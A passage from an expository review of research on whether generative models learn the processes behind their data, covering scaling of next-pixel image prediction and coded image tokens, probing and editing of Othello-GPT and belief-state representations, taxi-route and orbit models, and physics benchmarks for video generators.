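Their summary is that the data for generation must grow three to five times faster than the data for classification. I think this overstates the difference in growth. Between the first and last rows, the number of images grows about 7-fold for classifying and 11-fold for completing. "Three to five times" is closer to the ratio between the two amounts of data at a given budget. The difference in growth also depends on resolution. It was almost zero at 16 by 16 pixels, and larger at 64 by 64 than at 32 by 32.

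Choosing a model by its pixel loss would give one that is close to the best for classifying images but has too many parameters and too little data for generating them. The text scaling laws described earlier have the same limitation. Lower loss went with better results on both tasks, but classification and generation didn't improve at the same rate or for the same reasons. Yan and colleagues suspect that a model needs relatively few examples to learn broad categories and many more to learn the rare textures and arrangements that a convincing picture requires.

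### The projection to 80% accuracy

To check their method, Yan and colleagues trained models with five times the largest budget in the main experiment. They had forecast an accuracy of 46.39% and a Fréchet distance of 244, and the models achieved 46.41% and 240.

They then extended the trend to 10<sup>24</sup> operations, where it gives an ImageNet accuracy of 79.0% at 32 by 32 pixels and 84.9% at 64 by 64. This is almost 3,000 times the compute of their largest check, and they acknowledge that the trend may not hold that far. At 64 by 64, the projection adds 11.1 percentage points for every tenfold increase in compute, so it would pass 100% at about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations. The trend must flatten before then, but nobody knows whether it will do so before accuracy reaches 80%.

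Other methods already reach comparable accuracy with far less compute. MAE, which hides patches of a picture and trains a network to fill them in, took 4.6 × 10<sup>20</sup> operations. DINO, which trains a network to give matching representations to different views of the same picture, took 2.1 × 10<sup>20</sup>. Next-pixel prediction would need about 2,000 times as much compute as MAE and 5,000 times as much as DINO. DINO doesn't predict pixels, so its result gives some support to LeCun's view, at least if the aim is to recognise objects. However, a next-pixel model can also give a probability for each picture and generate new ones, which DINO can't do.

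Yan and colleagues expect pixel-by-pixel modelling to become feasible within five years. They assume that the compute used to train leading models keeps growing four- to fivefold a year, and that the supply of pictures is not the bottleneck. Over five years, that growth would multiply compute by about 1,000 to 3,100. If the forecast means going from their largest run to 10<sup>24</sup> operations, compute must grow by a factor of about 2,900, which requires a rate close to fivefold a year.

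But some developers already use that much compute to train on images and text together. *Emu3.5* (Emu3.5 Team, 2025) describes a model from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence with 34 billion parameters, trained on about 13 trillion tokens. By the same rule of six operations, its training took roughly 2.5 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, enough to train the projected pixel model. Its developers chose to predict coded patches instead, and the compute needed for high resolution is a good reason for that choice.

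### Pixels and coded patches

Doubling the width and height of a picture quadruples the number of pixels. A transformer also compares each position with all the earlier ones, so the number of comparisons grows 16-fold:

| Picture | Predictions | Pairs of positions to compare, per layer |
|---|---|---|
| 32 × 32, pixels | 1,024 | 0.5 million |
| 128 × 128, pixels | 16,384 | 134 million |
| 1,024 × 1,024, pixels | 1,048,576 | 550 billion |
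| 1,024 × 1,024, coded patches in Emu3.5 | 4,096 | 8.4 million |

An encoder network produces the codes by converting each area of 16 by 16 pixels into a list of numbers and replacing that list with the nearest entry in a learned codebook of 131,072 entries. That entry's position in the codebook is the token. A decoder network turns the tokens back into pixels. The main model treats image tokens like text tokens and trains on sequences that mix the two, with the usual log loss. The developers gave image tokens half the weight of text tokens in the loss, because otherwise the images would have dominated training.

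Even with optimised software, *Emu3.5* took 120 seconds to generate the 4,096 tokens of one picture in sequence. Generating a million separate pixels at that speed would take more than eight hours. The developers then adapted the model to fill in all the tokens of a picture in parallel over several rounds, which cut the time to 10 seconds and barely changed its test scores. The faster version learned mostly by next-token prediction but no longer generates pictures that way.

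Encoding a picture this way loses detail, because each patch takes 6,144 bits in raw form and is replaced by one of 131,072 codes, which can hold at most 17 bits. When Emu3.5 encoded 512 by 512 pictures and decoded them again, only 13% of small text and 72% of large text was still correct. A decoder that generates its own fine detail raised these figures to 19% and 82%. Further training of the main model can't recover what the encoder discarded, and the model's log loss measures how well it predicts the codes, not the picture. The lost detail matters less when the model makes its own picture, since it can make the writing large enough to stay readable. Emu3.5 scored 97.6% on a test of rendering long English text.

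Codes can also preserve meaning better than they preserve pixels. *LongCat-Next* (Meituan LongCat Team, 2026) presents a model that predicts text, image and audio tokens together. Its image encoder had already learned to support answering questions about pictures. Each area of 28 by 28 pixels gets eight codes. The first is a rough approximation, and each later one corrects part of the remaining error. The basic decoder makes overly smooth pictures, so another network adds plausible texture.

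The team tested whether coding harms understanding by training otherwise similar models on either codes or the encoder's uncoded output. With about 4 billion training tokens, the coded version answered 78.0% of questions about scanned documents correctly, compared with 88.2% for the uncoded one. With about 300 billion, both scored 96.0%, and the differences on four other tests were small, with each version ahead on some. Much of the coded version's early disadvantage came from having to learn the meaning of the codes from scratch.

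*LongCat-Next* also examines the conflict between recognising and generating, by comparing one model trained on 50 billion tokens of each task with two others, each trained on 100 billion tokens of a single task. After an adjustment for the smaller amount of data per task, the mixed model's loss was 0.006 higher than the specialist's on understanding and 0.02 lower on generation. A model can therefore learn both tasks together with little harm to either, though the best balance of data and parameters may differ between them, as Yan and colleagues found for pixels.

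## Whether accurate predictors learn the process behind the data

It is hard to tell whether a network like Image GPT uses the information a probe can read, because nobody can write down the full process that produces photographs. Researchers have therefore turned to games, artificial token sequences, street maps and simulated orbits, where they know the process exactly.

Many papers say that a network has a world model if it has learned such a process. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) defines a world model as a representation of a world, ideally a homomorphism, meaning that each event changes the representation in a way that matches the change in the world.

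### Othello-GPT

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board. Each new disc must trap a line of the opponent's discs between itself and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, on game records that list only the square chosen at each move. Its vocabulary has 60 tokens, one for each square except the four occupied at the start. The model never received the rules, the board's layout or the discs' colours.

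The researchers trained one version of the network on 20 million games of random legal moves and another on about 140,000 championship games. On new games, the move the network rated most probable was illegal 0.01% of the time for the first version and 5.17% for the second, compared with 93.29% for an untrained network. Memorised games can't explain these results, because the error rate was still only 0.02% when the researchers removed every training game that began with one particular opening move of the four possible.

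Li and colleagues then trained probes to read from the activations whether each square was empty, black or white. Linear probes got at least 20% of the squares wrong, not much better than on an untrained network. A probe with one hidden layer got 1.7% wrong, compared with about 26% on an untrained network.

A more powerful probe might work out part of the board for itself instead of reading it from the model's activations. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) largely removed this worry by changing the labels. Their linear probe identified whether each disc belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent with 99.6% accuracy, compared with about 75% when the labels were black and white. The player to move alternates, so a direction in the activations that represents "mine" corresponds to black on one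 move and white on the next. In *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023) reached 99.5% with the same labels and found that a linear probe worked even on a single-layer version of the model.

To find out whether the model uses this board, Li and colleagues edited it. They gave the model a partial game and adjusted the model's activations until the probe's output showed one disc changed, leaving the list of moves as it was. They then compared the model's top predictions with the legal moves on the edited board. If the edit had no effect, the predictions would contain an average of 2.68 errors, counting illegal moves included and legal moves missed. The actual average after the edit was 0.12. On boards that no legal game can reach, the errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06, so the model applied the rules to positions that could not have occurred in training.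 Nanda and colleagues got similar results by simply adding the "mine" or "yours" direction to the activations.

However, the model's internal representation of the board only partly explains its predictions. Nanda and colleagues found that, late in the game, the correct legal moves often appear in an earlier layer than the correct board. By then few squares are empty and most of those are legal moves, so a shortcut may be enough to predict them. Editing the represented board still changed the predicted moves, which suggests that the model uses more than one method at once.

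### Updating a belief state by hand

The moves of an Othello game determine the board exactly, but with most data the past leaves the hidden state uncertain, so the best predictor has to keep a probability for each possible state. These probabilities form the belief state that Next-Latent Prediction is designed to produce. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) tested whether ordinary next-token training also produces a belief state.

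One example is a process that repeats a cycle of three tokens: a 0, then a 1, then a random bit. The hidden state is the position in the cycle. Someone who starts reading at an unknown point should give each position a probability of 1/3.

Suppose the first token is 1. The fixed 1 always produces it, the random bit produces it half the time, and the fixed 0 never does. Multiplying by the starting probabilities gives 1/3, 1/6 and 0, which add up to 1/2. Dividing by that total gives a probability of 2/3 that the token was the fixed 1, in which case the random bit comes next, and 1/3 that it was the random bit, in which case the fixed 0 comes next. The same steps apply to each later token:

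| Tokens read | Fixed 0 comes next | Fixed 1 comes next | Random bit comes next | Probability that the next token is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 1, 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |

In general, if $\eta$ is the current row of probabilities and $T^{(x)}_{ij}$ is the probability that state $i$ produces token $x$ and moves to state $j$, the new belief state is

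$$\eta'=\frac{\eta\,T^{(x)}}{\eta\,T^{(x)}\mathbf{1}}$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones, so the denominator is the total that makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

A belief state contains more information than the next-token probabilities. After either "1, 0" or "0, 1", the next token is equally likely to be 0 or 1, but the probabilities for the token after that differ. "0, 1" can only be the two fixed tokens, so a random bit follows and then always a 0. After "1, 0", the token after next is 0 only a quarter of the time. A predictor that kept only its next-token probabilities could not tell these cases apart and would do worse one step later.

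### The geometry in the activations

Three probabilities that add up to 1 can be plotted as a point in a triangle, where each corner represents certainty about one state. The cycle above produces only a few points. For their main experiment, Shai and colleagues used a three-state process called Mess3, whose belief states form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales. They trained a four-layer transformer on the tokens alone, then fitted a linear map from its 64 activations to the three probabilities. The mapped activations formed the same fractal, which emerged gradually during training. When the researchers randomly reassigned the belief states among the inputs and fitted the map again, all the points landed in the middle of the triangle, so the fractal was not an artefact of the fitting.

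In Mess3 the next-token probabilities determine the belief state, so this result can't show that the network represents anything beyond those probabilities. The researchers therefore used a second process, which produces two random bits and then a third that is 1 if the first two differ. It has 36 belief states, many of which have identical next-token probabilities. Distances between the network's representations of these states closely matched distances between the true belief states, with an $R^2$ (the share of variation that a fit explains) of 0.95. For distances between next-token probabilities, $R^2$ was only 0.31.

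This geometry appeared only when Shai and colleagues combined the activations from all layers. The final layer needs only the next-token probabilities, so the network can drop other distinctions before that layer. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) reports the same geometry in recurrent networks, which have a different design from transformers.

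But a transformer built by hand predicts the second process perfectly without a linear representation, so accurate prediction doesn't require one. Shai and colleagues also didn't test whether their networks used the belief states they found.

In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) looked for belief states in six open language models with up to 9 billion parameters. They prompted the models with 20,000-letter sequences from 40 hidden processes, 30 of them newly designed, and did no further training. The models' predictions improved rapidly over the first 5,000 to 10,000 letters and then levelled off. After that, linear probes could read the belief states with a peak $R^2$ between 0.83 and 0.99.

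The researchers also replaced the belief state at the last ten positions with a different one. When they did this in the later layers, the models' predictions moved towards those the new state implied. Inserting a random belief state did not produce those predictions.

Some of the high $R^2$ values are weaker evidence than they look, because for three of the four kinds of process, activations produced by sequences with no long-range structure also gave surprisingly high values. The belief state includes the next-token probabilities, and the edits may have worked through those alone. Balcells and colleagues could not establish that the rest of the belief state affects later predictions. The models' predictions were also well short of ideal. The largest model typically predicted about as well as a rule that uses only the last four or five letters.

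### Good directions from an incoherent map

Some of the evidence against world models comes from testing predictions more than one token ahead. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) considered worlds with a finite number of states and fixed rules. They proved that a model has recovered the rules completely if and only if it allows exactly the legal next tokens after every legal sequence. But a model can be right about the next token nearly every time without having recovered most of the rules.

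In their example, players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, columns are rarely full, so a program that picks columns at random and keeps no record of the board makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

Vafa and colleagues proposed two stricter tests. The compression test checks whether the model allows the same continuations after two sequences that lead to the same state. The distinction test uses two sequences that lead to different states and checks whether the model allows the continuations that are legal after one but not the other, some of which are many tokens long.

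They applied the tests to routes through Manhattan, on a map with 4,580 intersections. Each training sequence gave a start, a destination and a list of directions such as north or east. They used real taxi pickups and dropoffs, and trained separate models on the shortest routes, on shortest routes with street lengths altered to imitate traffic, and on random routes. For new pairs of start and destination, 97% of the routes from the model trained on the unaltered shortest routes were the shortest possible.

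| Training routes | Legal next turns | Intersection read correctly by a probe | Compression score | Distinction score (recall) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | Nearly 100% | 91% | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Shortest, with traffic | Nearly 100% | 92% | 0.05 | 0.24 |
| Random | Nearly 100% | 99% | 0.50 | 1.00 |

The distinction test is a somewhat unfair measure of the first two models, because a perfect predictor of shortest routes should give almost no probability to a legal turn that leads the wrong way, and the test counts that as an error. This problem doesn't apply to the model trained on random routes, yet it still scored only 0.50 on compression. It often allowed different continuations after two routes that had reached the same intersection with the same destination.

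The researchers reconstructed the map implied by the random-route model by having it generate 6,400 routes and drawing the streets those routes would require. Many of the streets don't exist, and some run in impossible directions or pass over other streets. When the researchers instead added random errors to correct routes at the same rate as the model's errors, the resulting map looked much more like Manhattan. Occasional errors in following a correct map therefore don't fully explain the model's mistakes.

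The weaker maps made the models worse at handling detours. The researchers sometimes replaced a model's chosen turn with another legal one and let it continue. For the model trained on shortest routes, replacing 1% of turns cut the share of valid routes from 99% to 69%, and replacing 10% cut it to 8%. The model trained on random routes still completed 97% of its routes with half the turns replaced.

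Othello-GPT shows the same contrast. The version trained on random games did well on both tests and played almost perfectly after detours, while the version trained on championship games did badly on both tests and failed as soon as detours were introduced. Board probes had also been most accurate on the random-game version. Experts and taxi drivers avoid most legal moves, so their records leave out much of the evidence about the rules.

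### Testing what a model assumes when it learns something new

A network can represent the state of a world without relying on that representation when it learns a new task. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) introduces an inductive bias probe to test this. The probe fine-tunes the model on many small datasets and examines how the model extends each one to new cases. Unlike an ordinary probe, it does not use the model's activations.

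One test world is a line with five positions. The tokens are "left", "right" and "stay", and the state is the current position. The researchers randomly label each position 0 or 1, then fine-tune the model on 100 sequences to predict the label of the position where each sequence ends. They repeat this with 100 different sets of labels. From position 1, "right, right, left" and "right, stay" both end on position 2, so a model that has learned to represent sequences by their final position should give both the same label every time. It should often give different labels to sequences that end on different positions.

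Let $\phi(x)$ be the state after sequence $x$, and let $\hat m_D$ be the model after fine-tuning on dataset $D$. The two scores are

$$\text{respects state}=\Pr\big[\hat m_D(x)=\hat m_D(x')\mid \phi(x)=\phi(x')\big]$$

$$\text{distinguishes state}=1-\Pr\big[\hat m_D(x)=\hat m_D(x')\mid \phi(x)\ne\phi(x')\big]$$

A model that always outputs 1 scores perfectly on the first measure and zero on the second, so both are needed. The researchers rescale the results so that 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than an uninformative model.

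On the five-position line, a transformer whose top predictions were always legal scored 0.48 for respecting state and 0.68 for distinguishing it. An LSTM, an older kind of recurrent network, scored 0.78 and 0.92. On Othello, the transformer scored 0.70 and 0.62, while the same network with no training on Othello games scored 0.71 and 0.84. By this measure, learning to predict legal moves did not give the transformer a bias towards the board.

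Two different Othello boards can have the same legal moves, and the transformer was worse at distinguishing such pairs (0.46) than pairs with different legal moves (0.63). Next-token loss doesn't immediately penalize a model for confusing boards that allow the same moves, although the difference can matter later in the game.

### An accurate orbit predictor without a law of gravity

Vafa and colleagues also trained a transformer on 10 million simulated solar systems, with the positions of the planets and their sun as tokens. On new systems its predictions had an $R^2$ above 0.9999. They then tested whether it had learned Newton's law of gravitation, which gives the force between two bodies of masses $m_1$ and $m_2$ at a distance $r$ as

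$$F=G\,\frac{m_1m_2}{r^2}$$

They fine-tuned the model to predict the force, then used a program to search for a formula that described its predictions. Five random samples of solar systems gave five different formulas. One made the force proportional to $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, which does not depend on distance. When they ran the same search on a simple predictor that had the true masses, positions and velocities, the search found Newton's law every time.

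That comparison gives the simple predictor an advantage. A light planet's mass hardly affects its orbit, so nobody could work out the mass from the planet's positions. The researchers partly made up for this by including two correct force values from each test system in the fine-tuning data. They also trained a model on pairs of bodies with similar masses, which can be worked out from the bodies' motion. The formula for this model was $m_1/e^{r}$, which is still not Newton's. The five different formulas are better evidence that the predictions followed no simple law than that the model had learned five laws.

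In a smaller test, the researchers gave o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro a planet's orbit in the prompt, with the force at 10 of 450 points, and asked for the force at the other 440. Most of the answers were poor. These models had certainly encountered Newton's law in text, but the prompt didn't say the numbers were forces, so the test partly measured whether the models would recognise them as forces.

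### How the set-up leads to Kepler or Newton

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) offered an explanation for the missing law. The earlier study had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and made each bin a separate token. At that resolution, the Earth's orbit is about 140 bins wide. Each token started with a random vector, so the vectors for neighbouring bins were no more alike than those for distant bins until training brought them closer.

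Training did this only partly. In the orbit model's learned vectors, a linear read-out of the true coordinate had an $R^2$ of about 0.86. That preserves the rough layout, but a circular orbit came out as four blurred clouds, and a model that can't locate a planet accurately can't work out its distance from the sun. In smaller experiments, Liu and colleagues found that the shortfall depended on the number of bins $V$ and the number of training tokens $D$:

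$$1-R^2\approx 0.52\,\frac{V^{1.33}}{D^{1.15}}$$

By this formula, doubling the number of bins takes about 2.2 times as much data to keep the same quality.

The alternative is to give the network the coordinates as ordinary numbers. Vafa and colleagues had tried this and found it worked less well. Liu and colleagues found that this was because small errors built up during rollout until the planet fell into the sun or flew away. They fixed it by adding random noise to the past positions during training, so that the network learned to predict the correct next position from slightly wrong ones. With a suitable amount of noise, the continuous version beat the tokenised one at every data size they tested.

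This network still did not learn Newton's law. When it could attend to 100 past positions, linear probes could read the shape and orientation of the elliptical orbit almost perfectly ($R^2$ of about 0.998) but the force less well (about 0.9). This is closer to the approach of Johannes Kepler, who described orbits as ellipses before Newton explained them. When the researchers limited attention to the last two positions, the probes could read the force ($R^2$ of about 0.999) better than the ellipse (about 0.9).

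The equations of motion explain why. Over a short time step $\Delta t$, the next position is approximately

$$\mathbf r_{t+1}\approx 2\mathbf r_t-\mathbf r_{t-1}-(\Delta t)^2\,GM\,\frac{\mathbf r_t}{|\mathbf r_t|^3}$$

The first two terms give the planet's next position if it kept moving in a straight line at the same speed. The last term is the pull of the sun, whose mass is $M$. Suppose $GM=1$ and $\Delta t=0.2$, and the planet was at (0.980, −0.199) and is now at (1, 0). Continuing in a straight line would take it to (1.020, 0.199). The sun's pull moves it 0.04 to the left, to (0.980, 0.199), which is correct to three decimal places for a circular orbit.

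With two positions, a network can therefore predict well by computing the force. It could also work out the whole ellipse, but that takes many more steps. With 100 positions, fitting the ellipse becomes the better method. An orbit with the sun at one focus satisfies

$$\frac1r=A+B\cos\theta+C\sin\theta$$

where $\theta$ is the planet's direction from the sun. Three positions are enough to find $A$, $B$ and $C$, and the others help to average out the noise. Newton's method makes noise worse: if each position has an independent error of size $\sigma$, the straight-line part alone has an error of $\sqrt5\,\sigma$, or about 2.2 times as much. Longer contexts did give more accurate predictions in the experiment.

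So the training objective favoured Kepler's description, and the network learned forces only when the researchers removed the information that made the ellipse useful. They limited the input to two positions because they already knew that Newton's equations need only two. In an unfamiliar science, nobody would know in advance which restriction leads to the right law.

The reply also covers a simpler case, in which all planets orbit a sun of the same mass. Two positions are enough to calculate a planet's velocity but not how strongly its sun pulls on it, so a two-position window could not have been enough in the earlier study, where the sun's mass varied tenfold. Because Liu and colleagues relied on linear probes, they showed only that the force can be read from their network, not that the network would apply Newton's law to a new task.

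### Readable, used and carried over

These studies seem to conflict largely because they measure different things. A probe tests whether information can be read from a model's activations, which can guarantee little about how the model behaves. For example, a probe could find the current intersection more than 90% of the time in taxi models that treated two routes to the same intersection differently. Some video models likewise encode physics that their videos do not display. Editing the activations provides stronger evidence because it tests whether the model uses the information for a given prediction. Edits showed that Othello-GPT uses its representation of the board to predict moves, but they can't show whether that representation would help it learn anything else.

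Whether pretraining helps seems to depend on the new task. Vafa and colleagues' transformer had poor inductive bias scores, but training on Othello games still helped it learn other facts about the board. It reached 95.6% accuracy at predicting which colour had more discs, compared with 75.4% for a network that started from random weights. That task supplied a correct answer after every move, which may have made the existing representation easier to use than 100 arbitrary labels did.

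In *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, Park (2026) studied how a network adds new facts to a map it already has. He trained transformers on questions about 5,075 real cities, such as the distance between two of them or the angle formed by three. The cities appeared only as code numbers, and the models never received their coordinates. In a model trained on seven kinds of question, the activations formed a recognisable map of the world when plotted along their main directions of variation.

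Park then invented 100 cities in the Atlantic and fine-tuned the model on one kind of question about them. Training on angles also made the model much better at other kinds of question about the new cities, but after training on distances it could answer only distance questions. Training on distances together with a second kind of question often gave worse results than training on the better of the two alone.

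When the fine-tuning included distances, a probe trained on the old cities made errors nearly ten times as large in locating the new cities as when it didn't. A model that had the same cities in its original training placed them as accurately as any others, so their location in the ocean didn't cause the errors. Training on distance questions had apparently led the network to store the new cities somewhere other than in its map, much as models with the reversal curse store a fact in a form they can use to answer only one kind of question.

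Park does not know why distances have this effect, and the models were small. But the result illustrates Park's point that "linear probing only surfaces what we look for". The old cities were still on a clean map that the model could use for all seven kinds of question, so inspecting that map would not have revealed the problem.

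## Whether learned physics holds for conditions absent from training

The orbit models were accurate on new solar systems generated the same way as their training data. A model that had learned the law behind its data would also be accurate at speeds, sizes and combinations absent from that data. Researchers have tested this most thoroughly on video generators.

Most video generators do not predict the next pixel. As *Can World Simulators Reason?* (2025) notes, recent progress has come mainly from diffusion models, which learn by removing noise. Engineers take a training video $V$, usually after an encoder has compressed it, and mix it with random noise $\epsilon$:

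$$V_t=\sqrt{\gamma_t}\,V+\sqrt{1-\gamma_t}\,\epsilon$$

As $t$ rises, $\gamma_t$ falls from 1 to 0, so the mixture goes from the clean video to pure noise. The network receives the mixture, along with any opening frames, and learns to separate the video from the noise by minimizing the squared error. To make a new video, the program starts with pure noise and removes it step by step from all the frames together.

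The bits-per-pixel figures and scaling laws for pixel predictors therefore don't apply to these models, and neither does the criticism of teacher forcing, which depends on producing tokens in a fixed order. But the loss is still an average over the training data, so it rewards a model for getting the physics of those videos right. As with the two leap-year rules, it can't distinguish between rules that differ only outside that data.

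### Simulated balls

In *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024) tested whether learned physics holds for conditions absent from training. They trained diffusion models from scratch on videos from a two-dimensional simulator, so they knew exactly what the training data contained. Each video showed a ball moving at constant speed, two balls colliding without losing energy, or a thrown ball falling. The models received three frames, enough to work out the velocities, and generated the rest of a 32-frame video. A program located the balls in the generated frames and compared their velocities with the correct ones.

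The balls in the training videos had speeds from 1 to 4 units and radii from 0.7 to 1.5. On new videos within those ranges, a model with 22.5 million parameters, trained on 30,000 videos, had an average error of 0.022 for the ball at constant speed. A model with 310 million parameters, trained on 3 million videos, had an error of 0.012, close to the 0.010 that the measurement introduces. Outside those ranges, with speeds up to 6 and radii from 0.3 to 2, the larger model's error was 0.427, about 36 times its error within them.

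Neither more training data nor a larger model reliably reduced this error. For a model with 90 million parameters, the error was 0.433 with 30,000 videos, 0.328 with 300,000 and 0.358 with 3 million. A model with 456 million parameters did no better. Errors for collisions and falls were also about ten times as high outside the training range as inside it.

Kang and colleagues got a different result when they tested new combinations of familiar objects. They used a more complicated simulator in which a red ball and four other kinds of object, chosen from eight, fall and hit each other. Of the 70 possible combinations, they kept ten for testing and trained on up to 60 others. Ten people then judged whether the generated videos looked physically possible.

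| Combinations in training | Training videos | Model parameters | Judged implausible, familiar combinations | Judged implausible, new combinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.6 million | 456 million | 3% | 67% |
| 30 | 3 million | 456 million | 3% | 18% |
| 60 | 6 million | 456 million | 2% | 10% |
| 60 | 6 million | 90 million | 3% | 24% |

Even the set of six combinations included every pair of object kinds, so the training videos showed each kind interacting with every other. The models still failed on most new groups of four. Kang and colleagues conclude that variety matters more than the number of videos, but this experiment increased both. The judges also went by first impressions, so a video could pass without matching what the simulator would have produced.

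### Copying the nearest training case

The errors on conditions absent from training followed a pattern. When Kang and colleagues trained a model only on very slow and very fast balls, then showed it a ball at medium speed, the predicted ball tended to speed up or slow down towards one of the trained speeds. When the gap between the trained speeds was narrower, the model predicted the speeds in between correctly. Similarly, in collisions, errors were low for untrained pairs of speeds surrounded by trained ones and high for pairs outside the trained range.

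In another test, the training videos showed only balls moving quickly from left to right, and the model made slower balls move too fast. When the researchers added mirror images of these videos to the training data, some slow balls reversed direction. Kang and colleagues take this as evidence that the model was imitating the closest training video rather than applying a rule that motion continues. A ball at speed 1 moves less than three pixels over the three opening frames, which may make its direction easy to mistake.

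The researchers then set one property against another to find out what counts as a close match. They trained a model on red balls and blue squares, and showed it a red square. The square turned into a ball straight after the opening frames. Across 1,400 tests of colour against shape, the model kept the colour and changed the shape every time. Similar tests gave an order of priority:

$$\text{colour}>\text{size}>\text{velocity}>\text{shape}$$

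Kang and colleagues suggest that the model keeps the properties whose alteration would change the most pixels. Recolouring a square changes its whole surface, while turning it into a ball changes mainly the corners. They tested this with a ring, which differs from a ball in many more pixels than a square does. A red ring sometimes became a red ball and sometimes a blue ring, so the model no longer always kept the colour.

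The model didn't always copy. With a continuous range of sizes and speeds, it left most new pairings of the two unchanged. Starting from a pretrained model didn't help. Stable Video Diffusion, fine-tuned on the constant-speed task, had errors of 0.051 inside the training range and 0.908 outside it, both higher than those of a model trained from scratch.

### Real footage and combined laws

Simulated balls look nothing like the videos that commercial generators learn from, so *Do generative video models understand physical principles?* (Motamed, Culp and colleagues, 2025) tests models on real footage. Its benchmark, Physics-IQ, contains 396 videos of 66 scenes, such as a row of dominoes with a rubber duck in the middle, with each scene filmed twice from three angles. A model received up to three seconds of video, or a single frame, and had to generate the next five seconds. The score measures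 how closely the generated video matches the real one in where, when and how much movement occurs, and also pixel by pixel. A score of 100 means that the generated video is as close to the real one as a second take would be.

The best of eight models, VideoPoet, scored 29.5, and OpenAI's Sora scored 10.0. VideoPoet predicts tokens in sequence, as a language model does, but its score is weak evidence for that method over diffusion, because the winning version received several frames. Given only one frame, VideoPoet scored 20.3, below Runway Gen 3's 22.8. The benchmark also penalises camera cuts, which Sora often added.

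Across the eight models, Motamed and colleagues found no significant correlation between how realistic the videos looked and how well they followed physics, although eight models are too few to rule one out. Sora had the worst physics score, yet when Gemini 1.5 Pro was asked to pick the generated video from a pair, it was right only 55.6% of the time for Sora, barely better than chance. Some errors followed patterns in the training data. In an early trial, a model turned a red pool table green as soon as it began to generate.

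Newer generators still have trouble. *Apple-π* (2026) tested 11 models on 400 videos of classical mechanics, most of them simulated and the rest real. The first frame includes labels for quantities such as mass and speed. The models have to copy the labels, pick out the objects, choose the right formula, draw the scene at a later moment, and generate the full motion. Some scenes combine laws, such as a ramp that launches an object into the air, so the speed at the bottom of the ramp determines the flight. The five video models had these scores, out of 1:

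| Model | Gravity | Momentum | Newton's first law | Combined laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seedance 2.0 | 0.450 | 0.510 | 0.495 | 0.389 |
| VBVR-Wan2.2 | 0.347 | 0.375 | 0.459 | 0.387 |
| Veo 3.1 | 0.288 | 0.314 | 0.420 | 0.235 |
| Wan2.2 | 0.245 | 0.274 | 0.344 | 0.200 |
| HunyuanVideo-1.5 | 0.128 | 0.205 | 0.272 | 0.183 |

*Apple-π* attributes the lower scores on combined laws to a failure to carry positions and speeds over from one law to the next. That explanation fits Seedance, Veo and Wan2.2, but the other two did worse on gravity alone than on combined laws. The scores also depend partly on reading labels and following format instructions. Seedance scored only 0.315 on generating the full motion, compared with 0.473 overall. Two image generators with strong language abilities, GPT Image 2 and Nano Banana 2, scored about 0.70 overall but only about 0.41 on motion, even though they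 had to draw just a few frames of it.

Neither benchmark can establish what was missing from the models' training videos. Unusual gravity is a safer test of unfamiliar conditions, because little real footage shows it. *PhysResponse* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) specified the strength of gravity in the prompt, then estimated the gravity in each generated video from the simulation that matched it best. Across ten models, the rank correlation between the prompted and estimated values ranged from −0.13 to +0.16, compared with +0.77 for correct videos. One model, told to use the Moon's gravity of 1.62 m/s², produced motion that matched 11.8 m/s², which is stronger than the Earth's gravity. Fine-tuning on 72,000 simulated videos reduced such errors, even for kinds of interaction absent from the fine-tuning data.

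These results support the conclusion of the survey *World Models* (2026) that video generators capture regularities that accompany physical laws, such as objects falling, without enforcing those laws.

### Physical information inside the models

A generator might still represent physics internally and fail to use it. In *The Invisible Hand of Physics*, Esmati, Nath and colleagues (2026) looked for such representations in three diffusion models with 1.3 to 2 billion parameters. They used pairs of clips, one physically possible and one impossible, for example because an object vanishes. A diffusion model normally turns noise into video, so they ran the process backwards, from each clip to noise, and recorded the activations along the way. They then trained linear probes on these activations to tell possible clips from impossible ones.

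On clips held out from the probes' training, the probes for the best model were right 81.27% of the time. Probes on the compressed video that the models receive as input were right 50% of the time, which is chance, so the network itself must have made the information readable. V-JEPA 2, which predicts abstract representations, the kind of design LeCun favours, reached 71.36%, so that design is evidently not the only way to learn this kind of information. The probes could also recover the starting position and speed of the falling balls in Kang and colleagues' videos, with an $R^2$ of at least 0.88.

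The information was easiest to read in the middle and later layers. But when Esmati and colleagues added noise to one layer at a time during generation, noise in the early layers often lowered the plausibility of the result the most, as measured by the probes. The layers where probes read physics best are therefore often not the ones that matter most for producing it. The researchers describe their results as largely correlational. They also ran the main probes on the benchmark clips rather than on the generators' own faulty videos, so they did not show that a model represents an error while generating it.

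### A lamp in an earthquake

The most favourable evidence comes from *Physical Laws without Physics Loss?* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which fine-tuned six pretrained video generators on 5,206 simulated clips of a pendulum, a lamp hanging from a ceiling during an earthquake. Each model received a first frame and the ceiling's motion, and generated 12 seconds of video in two-second pieces, starting each new piece from the end of the previous one. The training used only the ordinary denoising loss, with no term for physics.

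Small swings of a pendulum all take about the same time, but wide ones take longer. If $T_n$ is the time for a very small swing and $\theta_0$ is the widest angle in radians, the time is

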